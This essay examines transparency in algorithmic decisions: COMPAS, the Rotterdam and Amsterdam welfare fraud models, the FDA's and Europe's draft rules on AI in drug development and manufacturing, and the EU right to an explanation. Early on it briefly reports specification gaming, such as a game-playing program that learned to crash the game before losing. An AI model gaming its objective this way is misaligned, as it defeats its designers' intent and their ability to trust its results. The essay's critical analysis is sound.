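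Disclosure works less well for inductive risk. Designers can state how they weighted false positives and false negatives, but these errors are counted against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be wrong. Nyrup's example is an American health programme that used past spending to measure patients' needs. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other patients who were just as ill, so the system underestimated their needs. The designers may have chosen spending because the data were plentiful, and a statement of their motives would not have revealed the harm. Finding it required comparing the predictions with independent evidence of illness. ProPublica attempted the same kind of check on COMPAS, but it relied on arrests, which are only a partial record of crime.

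Specification gaming, in which a system meets its formal target in a way its designers did not want, is an even harder problem. One program built to play a computer game learned to crash it just before losing. A skin-lesion classifier learned that doctors photograph malignant lesions next to a ruler more often than benign ones. The designers' values explain neither result, and prospective transparency helps only if someone notices the problem. If COMPAS really is a simple formula, it is less prone to specification gaming than a neural network.

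### Whether disclosing values helps

Philosophers of science disagree about how much value transparency can achieve. Kevin Elliott defends it because disclosure warns people that a result may promote values they reject, and may let them reanalyse the result or influence later decisions. Andrew Schroeder doubts that disclosure can do this much, because people without expertise usually can't work out what a study would have concluded under different values. He would prefer that scientists rely on values with democratic support. COMPAS strongly supports this view. A defendant who learns that the designers tolerated many false positives can't ask for a score from a company with other priorities, so it matters more that a legislature or court decides how to weigh false positives against false negatives than that the company discloses how it did so.

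Stephen John worries that openness can destroy well-placed trust. If the public wrongly believes that good science is free of values, an honest account of how scientists work will make sound results look corrupt. Similarly, a judge who reads a list of a tool's defects may fall back on intuition, whose defects nobody lists. Rudin and colleagues themselves think that judges deciding without data are more biased and less consistent than risk scores. John's worry counts against vague warnings more than against publishing error rates, which would let a judge compare the tool with intuition.

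C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders will start to act only on reasons outsiders can follow, which wastes their skill. The objection has force for an experienced parole officer who senses that someone has changed. It does not justify keeping a formula secret, because a formula has no tacit skill to lose when other people read it.

### A reason for a patient and a reason for a prisoner

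Even a full and accurate explanation may be the wrong kind. Sullivan imagines HRisk+, a cancer-risk score as secret and opaque as COMPAS. Doctors use it to choose patients for extra screening or medical trials. Suppose both tools use the person's postcode. In the cancer case, the area has a toxic-waste site, and in the COMPAS case, the police make more arrests there.

A patient told "people in your area get this cancer more often" has a satisfactory reason for the extra screening. A prisoner denied parole because people in his area reoffend more often could object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. Similarly, a doctor may choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's identical twin, but a judge may not base a sentence on the crimes of the defendant's twin. Sullivan concludes that an explanation of a parole decision has to connect the statistics with morally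 relevant facts about the individual, while the medical explanation does not have to. Loomis made a version of the prisoner's objection when he claimed a right to an individualized sentence.

Sullivan attributes the difference to fairness and justice, which matter more in the courtroom than in the clinic. But errors also have different consequences in the two examples. Extra screening mostly benefits the patient, and a false positive means perhaps a lost afternoon and some worry. Denying parole protects other people, and a false positive keeps the prisoner locked up for months or years longer. If a hospital used HRisk+ to refuse patients an organ transplant because of their postcode, the patients would probably object much as the prisoner does, although the decision would still be medical.

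The postcode is also better evidence about cancer than about crime. Toxic waste can cause cancer in anyone who lives near it. Heavy policing makes arrests more likely but does not show that a resident is more likely to commit a crime, so the prisoner's score has high link uncertainty.

Error costs and weak evidence don't account for every objection to using postcodes in risk scores. Even if the postcode predicted actual crimes very accurately, many people would think it wrong to keep a man in prison because of what his neighbours do, since he, unlike a tumour, can decide to act differently. If they are right, courts need to know whether a score relies on the postcode even when this makes the score more accurate, because lower error rates would not make the postcode an acceptable reason to keep him in prison.

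## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Starting in 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Outsiders could not run COMPAS, but reporters obtained Rotterdam's model, and in 2023 the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published tests of it. Amsterdam tried to avoid similar problems with a simpler system that it tested for bias in advance, but abandoned it after a live pilot.

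### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for the Rotterdam investigation explains that the city's model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data and produces a number, and each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined 500 trees into a risk score between 0 and 1. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood and Dutch skills. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, 54 of these inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments.

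The city ranked everyone by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The model was trained on records of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of recipients whom the city picked at random. Many of the 12,707 had been investigated because of anonymous tips or checks on particular groups, so the data partly reflected whom people had suspected in the past. Deliberate fraud and honest mistakes on forms were also recorded in the same category.

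### What the errors cost

A false positive puts an honest person through an intrusive investigation. A false negative costs the city money and can also hurt the recipient, who may have to repay more the longer an overpayment continues. Rotterdam gave this growing debt as a reason for finding irregularities quickly.

According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this means that it found 50 per cent more irregularities, the results of 1,000 investigations would be as follows.

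| Method | Irregularities found | People investigated for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 210 | 790 |
| Model | 315 | 685 |

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance data, called the model "essentially random guessing". Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy assessment for a replacement model, reports that the old model led to more stopped benefits and repayments than random selection. The table is compatible with the city's claim. Finding 105 extra cases has some value, but more than two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

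By the threshold formula, investigating people with a 31.5 per cent chance of an irregularity is worthwhile only if missing an irregularity is at least 2.2 times as bad as investigating someone who has none. That may be true of organised fraud but not of a small payment that someone forgot to report. The training data did not separate the two, so officials could not tell from the score which kind of case they were likely to miss.

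### Changing one input at a time

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Rotterdam handed over the source code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and eventually the model file. It refused on privacy grounds to release the training data, but accidentally left them in the code of a web page that charted each variable. The data included neither names nor the outcomes of the investigations.

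The reporters first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the whole data set, set everyone's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the gender input. They counted a score as high-risk if it was higher than 90 per cent of the scores in the training data.

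| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times the expected share of high-risk scores | 1.09 times the expected share (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

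The middle column shows which groups the model flagged more often, and the last column shows whether the characteristic itself raised the score. Parents scored higher mostly because of other characteristics common among parents, such as a past relationship. For women, the other inputs partly offset the effect of gender, so a city that compared only the average scores of men and women would have underestimated how much being a woman raised the score.

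Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The scores for young people were based on very little data, because the training set contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

### Where changing one input misleads

Changing one input alone can create an impossible person, such as a parent with zero children. The reporters found more than 130 links between variables and changed linked variables together. They still could not rule out all odd combinations, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Changing the asthma variable in the pneumonia data would have raised the same problem.

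Testing one variable at a time can also understate an effect spread over several. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the reporters changed the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be labelled high-risk as people with good Dutch. This effect was larger than that of the language requirement alone.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Men and women follow different branches of a decision tree, with different questions on each, so changing the gender in a person's record may raise one person's score and lower another's. Gradients were useful for weather models but would not help here, because a tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off and then jumps.

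### Changing several inputs together

To see how inputs combine, the reporters invented "Sara", a single mother with money problems. They started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man and changed it step by step into hers. In the table, position 30,000 is the highest risk, and people above about 27,000 were likely to face an investigation. The last column is calculated from the positions.

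| Change | New position | Places moved | Rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,815 | – | – |
| Female | 21,357 | 4,542 | 0.41 |
| Two children | 23,491 | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 28,717 | 1,959 | 0.48 |

No single change would have put the man among those likely to be investigated, but all of them together did. However, the number of places each change moved a person up the ranking is a poor guide to which change mattered most. The reporters did not have the real ranking, so they simulated one from a bell curve with the average and spread that the city had given them. On a bell curve, many people score near the middle and few near the top, so being female moved Sara past more than twice as many people as her money problems did, even though the money problems raised her score slightly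 more. The size of each step may also depend on the order in which the reporters made the changes.

A second invented person, "Yusef", had moved to the Netherlands from Iraq. Speaking Arabic and not Dutch moved the typical man up 3,396 places in the ranking. Sharing a flat in a neighbourhood with many migrants added another 5,245 places, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects added 3,290 more, which put Yusef at position 28,746. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent scored as high-risk, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

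### What the list of variables did not reveal

Even a published list of the model's variables would have been useful, because it would have shown that the model used age, gender and language. The Rotterdam Court of Audit had warned in 2021 that using Dutch fluency could lead to discrimination, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that examining the model's categories could have exposed its biases before the city used it.

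But the list would not have shown whether a variable raised or lowered the score, or by how much. It also would not have shown how the model treated caseworkers' comments. The model recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their comments would affect the score. Another variable recorded a person's language as a number, and about half the people had a 0, which the city could not explain.

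Without the outcomes of the investigations, the reporters could not tell from their tests whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021.

### Amsterdam's simpler model

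Smart Check, which Amsterdam started designing in 2019, screened new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's model ranked people already receiving welfare. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

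Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a close relative of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, so people could see how each input affected the score. It used only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for the Amsterdam investigation reports that the city immediately agreed to share its documents and code. To protect applicants' privacy, the city itself ran the reporters' tests on the real data and gave the reporters only the totals.

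Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. The original model flagged 43.9 per cent of non-Dutch applicants whose applications needed no investigation, compared with 25.9 per cent of Dutch ones. Among flagged applicants, however, a larger share of the Dutch had been flagged by mistake (39.6 against 33.3 per cent), the same kind of conflict between error rates as with COMPAS. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

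Its data scientists did this by giving past problem applications from people with non-Western nationalities less weight in training and their sound applications more, and by doing the reverse for people with Western nationalities. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged about the same share of both groups, and in an internal test it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022, two months before the city first ran the model. It wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, such as bias against migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had increased another gap, between parents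 and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check over about three months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flagged applications that needed investigating was hardly any higher. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the bias the city had tried to correct.

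The cut-off helps explain the extra investigations. Smart Check flagged cases scoring above 0.56, but more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent. If 7 per cent was also the true share in the pilot, and the training share was exactly half, a case scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. Using that cut-off would then mean treating a missed problem as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which the city did not intend. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

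Some of that bias may have been chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22 per cent gap would mean 88 women and 72 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, though he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. But more testing would have exposed more applicants to the model's mistakes.

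Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and told the city council a few months later that it would have been hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that stopping also had a downside, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

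### What the cities have done since

Amsterdam has not returned to using AI for this purpose, and Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that it would not do so again. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the public algorithm register, marks the system as "out of use" but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot and omits the pilot's results.

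Rotterdam planned a more readable replacement model, trained only on people it had investigated at random, which would remove the effect of past tips and suspicions. According to the privacy assessment, a model trained on such data is by definition better than random selection. That claim is too strong, because a model can learn patterns that don't hold for new people.

The city also planned to drop any variable with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic, and to look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. Four variables unrelated to each other, each with a correlation of 0.24, would all pass, but together they would have a correlation of 0.48 with the characteristic. The assessment is therefore right to also check whether the final list of selected people contains too many from any group.

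By August 2024, Rotterdam's leaflet for recipients, *Heronderzoek* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2024), described only random selection and checks on particular topics. Meijer (2024) reported to the city council that 89 per cent of the reviews in 2023 had found the benefit lawful (*Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijche check'*). *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) sets out new rules that require a human rights assessment and a public register entry for high-risk algorithms.

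### Whether disclosure lets people game the score

Officials often object that people who know how a fraud model works can change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Dutch state made this argument in 2020, when a court examined SyRI, a secret national system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. Rotterdam cited privacy as its reason for withholding its training data.

Most of what Rotterdam disclosed would be hard to exploit. Recipients cannot change their age or write their caseworkers' assessments. They can pass the Dutch exam, but the city wants them to. Some inputs are easier to manipulate, such as how often a person emails the city. In Amsterdam, an applicant could hide assets to get a lower score, but that is the kind of fraud the city is looking for, and a fraudster would have a reason to do it even without knowing about the model.

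Publishing a model's exact cut-offs and weights is riskier than publishing a list of its variables, because a dishonest applicant could use them to work out which false answer to give. That is a reason to be cautious about publishing them while the model is in use, but not a reason to withhold them from auditors. Outsiders can check a model without seeing applicants' records, as in Amsterdam, where the city ran their tests and returned totals.

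Neither case shows whether people would game a published model. Rotterdam had already suspended its model when the reporters published their findings, and the Amsterdam pilot was not designed to detect gaming. The possible loss in Rotterdam was limited, however, because the city could have gone back to random selection if gaming had made the model useless. It would then have found 105 fewer irregularities per 1,000 investigations.

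### What an audit can find that a claimant cannot

Rotterdam's welfare recipients could request their data, score and rank, but had no way to interpret them. The Pulitzer Center also reports that government-backed auditors found in 2021 that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. For the replacement model, the city planned to tell people on request how it had selected them, their score and how important each variable was in the model.

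With a better explanation, Yusef might have learned that his score was high because of his Dutch exam, his housing and his caseworker's doubts. If he had passed the exam, he could have corrected the record. An audit of group averages would probably miss an error like that. But his explanation would not have revealed that the model had hardly any data on young people, or that it treated praise and criticism alike. The reporters found these faults by examining the training data and how the city had coded it.

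Smart Check is an even clearer example because it was simple enough to explain exactly. An applicant could have seen how much each of the 15 inputs contributed to the score, and neither gender nor nationality was among them. Every explanation could have been completely faithful while the model still made more mistakes about one group than another. The city found this disparity by checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes in each group. To estimate how many problems a model misses, auditors also need to investigate some people it did not flag, preferably chosen at random.

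## Drug regulators' rules that scale evidence to the cost of error

Drug regulators are trying to write general rules for how much testing a model needs, which Amsterdam and Rotterdam each had to work out for themselves with their fraud models. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance under which companies would provide more evidence for an AI model when a mistake could do more harm. A European draft from July 2025 would also have manufacturers record which features a model relied on.

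### The FDA's seven steps

The American draft, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and uses that don't affect patients, drug quality or study results, such as drafting documents. Its recommendations are not binding. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions from 2016 to 2023 that had AI components.

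The FDA wants companies to establish a model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance for a particular purpose, backed by evidence. They would do this in seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role, including how people will use its output and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
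4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the context of use.

Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The company rates each separately, and model risk rises with either. The model's design does not affect the rating, so a simple formula and an opaque neural network that do the same job have the same model risk.

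This is Rudner's principle with the addition that a model needs less evidence if other information would probably stop its mistake from causing a wrong decision. The agency adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. Unlike neural networks, these simulations contain dependencies that their builders put in by hand.

### Who goes home, and which vials are full

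The FDA works through the first three steps for two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and baseline characteristics, and to send low-risk participants home. The decision would depend only on the model, so the model's influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment, so the decision consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

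Drug B is an injectable drug in vials that hold several doses. A camera system with an AI model would check the fill level of every vial. If a vial contains too little, staff may be unable to withdraw the full amount or may combine vials to make up a dose, which can lead to medication errors. The FDA therefore rates the decision consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

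The rating for Drug B depends on which fault the manufacturer is worried about. Suppose workers measure 50 randomly chosen vials from a large batch. If the model overlooks a fault that affects 10 per cent of the vials, the sample has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one faulty vial. That chance falls to about 40 per cent if the fault affects 1 per cent of the vials, and to about 5 per cent if it affects one in 1,000. The sample therefore protects patients from a badly adjusted filling machine, but would probably miss an occasional underfilled vial. For rare faults, the model is almost the only evidence, so its influence is high.

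For Drug A, the threshold formula shows how much evidence a high-risk model might need. Suppose missing a reaction is 1,000 times as bad as keeping someone in hospital needlessly. Then anyone whose risk is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, should stay in hospital. If the company tests the model on 300 people the model rates as low risk, and none has a reaction, the true rate among such people could still be as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To lower this limit to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 3,000 such people with no reactions, more than many trials include.

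### What companies would disclose

Most of the detail is in step 4. The FDA may ask for everything in the table and more for a high-risk model, but very little for some low-risk models.

| Subject | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs, architecture, features and how the developers chose them, parameters, and the reason for this type of model |
| Data | Where the data came from, how people labelled them, and why they suit the context of use |
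| Training | Learning method, loss function and other settings, any pre-trained model, calibration, and software quality control |
| Performance | Results on independent test data, with confidence intervals |
| Uncertainty | How the company estimated the uncertainty of predictions, and the model's limitations and possible biases |

Some of this is value transparency. The loss function can show how heavily the designers penalised each type of error, a choice Karaca identified as a value judgment made during training. An account of how the data were labelled could reveal the sort of leaning Douglas found in readings of the rat livers.

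The FDA asks much less about the grounds of an inference, meaning the features and dependencies a model relied on for a given output. It acknowledges that people may find it hard to understand how models reach their conclusions, and its remedy is "methodological transparency", a description of how the company developed the model. From this description, a reviewer might learn that the model for Drug A uses kidney function, but not whether poor kidney function raises or lowers the predicted risk, or why a particular participant was sent home. Rotterdam's list of variables left out the same kinds of information.

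The FDA also warns that AI models may be highly sensitive to changes in their inputs, but it recommends monitoring performance over time and does not ask companies to change the inputs and record what happens. A footnote describes a shortcut in which a model learns features of particular groups of patients that have little to do with anatomy or disease in general. Companies would have to describe possible biases, but would not have to search for such features inside the model.

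If the evidence is too weak in step 7, the company can bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the type of model. Otherwise it has to revise or give up the proposed use. Some of these options make the decision safer without anyone learning more about the model. For example, a doctor could examine every participant whom the model rates as low risk. But if the doctor simply accepts the model's rating, the model's influence hasn't actually fallen. The FDA anticipates this by asking companies to test the person and the model together.

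### When performance evidence is enough

The model for Drug A could perform well in tests and still have a dangerous fault. Everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital, so all the data describe people under close observation. If nurses watched participants with poor kidney function especially carefully and treated them before a full reaction developed, the records would show few reactions in this group, and the model would learn to send such people home. The same problem produced the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

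The FDA suggests using a different clinical trial as a source of independent test data. This would expose many faults, such as reliance on one laboratory's way of measuring blood samples. But the model would still pass if nurses in the second trial also treated these participants early.

The FDA asks companies to explain how the test data apply to the context of use, and a careful reviewer might notice that nobody in the data went home. But, as with asthma, someone would have to find out which variable was causing the problem, for example by changing the kidney values and seeing how the scores change. The company could then relabel early treatment as a reaction and retrain the model.

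Knowing how the model works matters far less for Drug B, because workers can measure how much liquid is in a vial before any patient receives the drug. The manufacturer can therefore find the model's error rate under the conditions in which it will be used. If there is enough of this evidence for the level of risk, an explanation of the model can be unnecessary. This approach does not work for Drug A, because nobody can observe what happens to low-risk participants at home without sending them there. The FDA can ask for more information about high-risk models, which could usefully include tests of how their outputs respond to changed inputs.

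### Europe's draft rules for medicines factories

The draft *Annex 22* would add AI to the rules on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on their
draft from July to October 2025. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in manufacturing, so it would apply to the vial checks for Drug B but not to the trial of Drug A. The European Medicines Agency is preparing separate guidance on AI in clinical development and aims to complete it in 2027, according to notes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026).

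During testing, the system would have to record which features contributed to each decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, manufacturers should use SHAP, LIME, heat maps or similar tools to highlight these features. Before anyone approves the test results, someone has to review whether the features are relevant and appropriate. This requirement applies to test cases, not to every vial the system inspects later.

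The system would also log a confidence score for each test result. If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model answer "undecided". A person could then measure the vial, as in the earlier calculation of when to refer a case to a reviewer. This works only if the score falls when the model is likely to be wrong.

Another rule, headed "No decrease", requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Applying it can involve an unstated choice between kinds of error. Suppose that 100 vials out of 100,000 are underfilled. Human inspectors miss 5 of them and wrongly reject 999 good vials, while the model misses 3 and wrongly rejects 1,998. The model is better only if releasing a bad vial is more than about 500 times as bad as throwing away a good one. The draft makes an expert on the manufacturing process responsible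 for the criteria, so that expert has to make this value judgment.

The draft also allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records. In critical cases this may mean reviewing every output.

### Whether a rule should name attribution methods

The feature review has the right aim, because a model that passes its tests for a bad reason may fail when conditions change, but its tools are unreliable. The X-ray studies found that some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned, and that attribution scores for individual pixels did little better than guessing. A map that highlights the surface of the liquid could reassure a reviewer even if the model is responding to a reflection on the glass.

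The draft does present the methods only as examples, and a vial is an easier subject than a chest X-ray because the reviewer knows that the liquid level should matter. A map that highlights the conveyor belt would be a good reason to investigate. Attribution can therefore help reviewers decide what to test next, but it is poor evidence for approving a model.

The manufacturer could get better evidence by filling vials to known levels and then varying their lighting, labels and positions. If the model's answers change only with the volume, they probably have a sound basis. The draft already calls for test data that cover all common and rare variations, so this would take little extra work.

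In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an error that individual reviews missed but group comparisons revealed. He was advising a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure in a factory. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave lower ratings when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing.

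A tool that highlights words in a report would probably not have helped, because it cannot highlight a missing word. Other parts of Annex 22 are better suited to catching this fault. The draft asks manufacturers to divide test data into subgroups, for example by site, and to monitor whether new inputs still resemble those they tested the model on.

The rule should still require manufacturers to check the features, but let them choose the method and require them to show that it works. For example, they could train a copy of the model on pictures in which every underfilled vial has a small mark, then see whether the method reveals that the copy relies on the mark. Without this requirement, a company can comply by producing a SHAP chart without showing that it is reliable.

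### What different users need

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop in March 2025 on what different people need from explanations. The workshop covered AI in medical devices, not drugs. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the participants' views, not official policy.

| User | What participants said they need |
|---|---|
| Developers | An understanding of how the system works, so that they can fix faults |
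| Regulators | Proof that the system is safe, and an account of how it behaves across all predictions |
| Clinicians | The reasons for a particular output, so that they can judge whether it fits medical practice |
| Patients | A plain account of how someone reached a decision about their health, so that they can give informed consent |

Participants thought that too much detail could reduce people's confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. They suggested short summaries that users can expand. They also wanted each system to show what it had left out. One example was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments using patients' records and medical guidelines. Its suggestions may not account for a patient's social circumstances or preferences if these are not in the record, and a doctor who sees only a list of the factors it used might not notice.

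The workshop also raised doubts about the tools named in Annex 22. Participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which need explaining too. They suggested comparing several methods, because agreement might indicate reliability. But methods that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, for example, applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients. Participants also saw a benefit in checking whether clinicians find the explanations plausible. This check can expose an absurd model, but a pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest tubes could still pass.

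The table helps explain why the American and European drafts leave out patients' need for an explanation of their own case. Both drafts concern evidence that companies provide to regulators or inspectors. In Europe, any right to an explanation comes from other laws, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Generative models and the status of the drafts

The FDA's draft does not rule out any type of model, but Annex 22 would bar three types from critical uses in manufacturing: models that keep learning during use, models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, and generative models, including large language models.

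Many companies objected. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), the notes of a February meeting. At that meeting, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under strict risk controls. The engineering society ISPE had asked for the same in its comments. Regulators took no position at the meeting.

By May the drafters were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that they had to decide whether to base the rule on a model's impact on patients and products instead of on whether its outputs are deterministic.

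An impact-based rule would fit the argument from inductive risk better. Identical outputs let an inspector repeat a test, but they don't make a model accurate. A deterministic model that always misses the same 1 per cent of underfilled vials is worse than a probabilistic one that misses any such vial once in 200 attempts. The manufacturer can estimate the second model's error rate by repeating the test, but would have to record each output because an inspector could not reproduce it later.

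EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including whether guardrails can reliably catch fabricated data and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models regardless of safeguards. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations led all six topics. The agency also invited academics and other regulators, but its list of invited groups does not mention patients, who would bear much of the harm from a faulty medicine.

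Neither draft was final by autumn 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of the year for sending a final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission. Bhandari wrote on 4 November that the annex was still a consultation draft.

The FDA's guidance is not among the final documents in the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers January to 20 October 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. But work has continued. In January, the FDA and the European agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, and RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the FDA's drug centre now plans guidance on checking AI software in manufacturing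 and clinical studies.

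## The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

European law gives people a right to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. The leading case on this right arose from a phone contract for ten euros a month.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A credit agency can owe this information even when another company turns the customer away, because the court held in 2023, in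 a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

An error in CK's case would have done little harm. Either a customer would have been wrongly refused a phone contract, or the phone company would have been left with some unpaid ten-euro bills. But credit agencies also supply scores to lenders, and the same error could lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage.

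Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation, so CK went to court again.

More seriously, the score the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit, so it apparently did not come from the calculation that had led to the refusal. She could notice this only because the score contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her an equally irrelevant but low score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

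The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

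### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", not some other calculation, so the explanation must be what AI researchers call faithful.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process isn't enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A separate part of the same right of access lets people check whether the data are correct.

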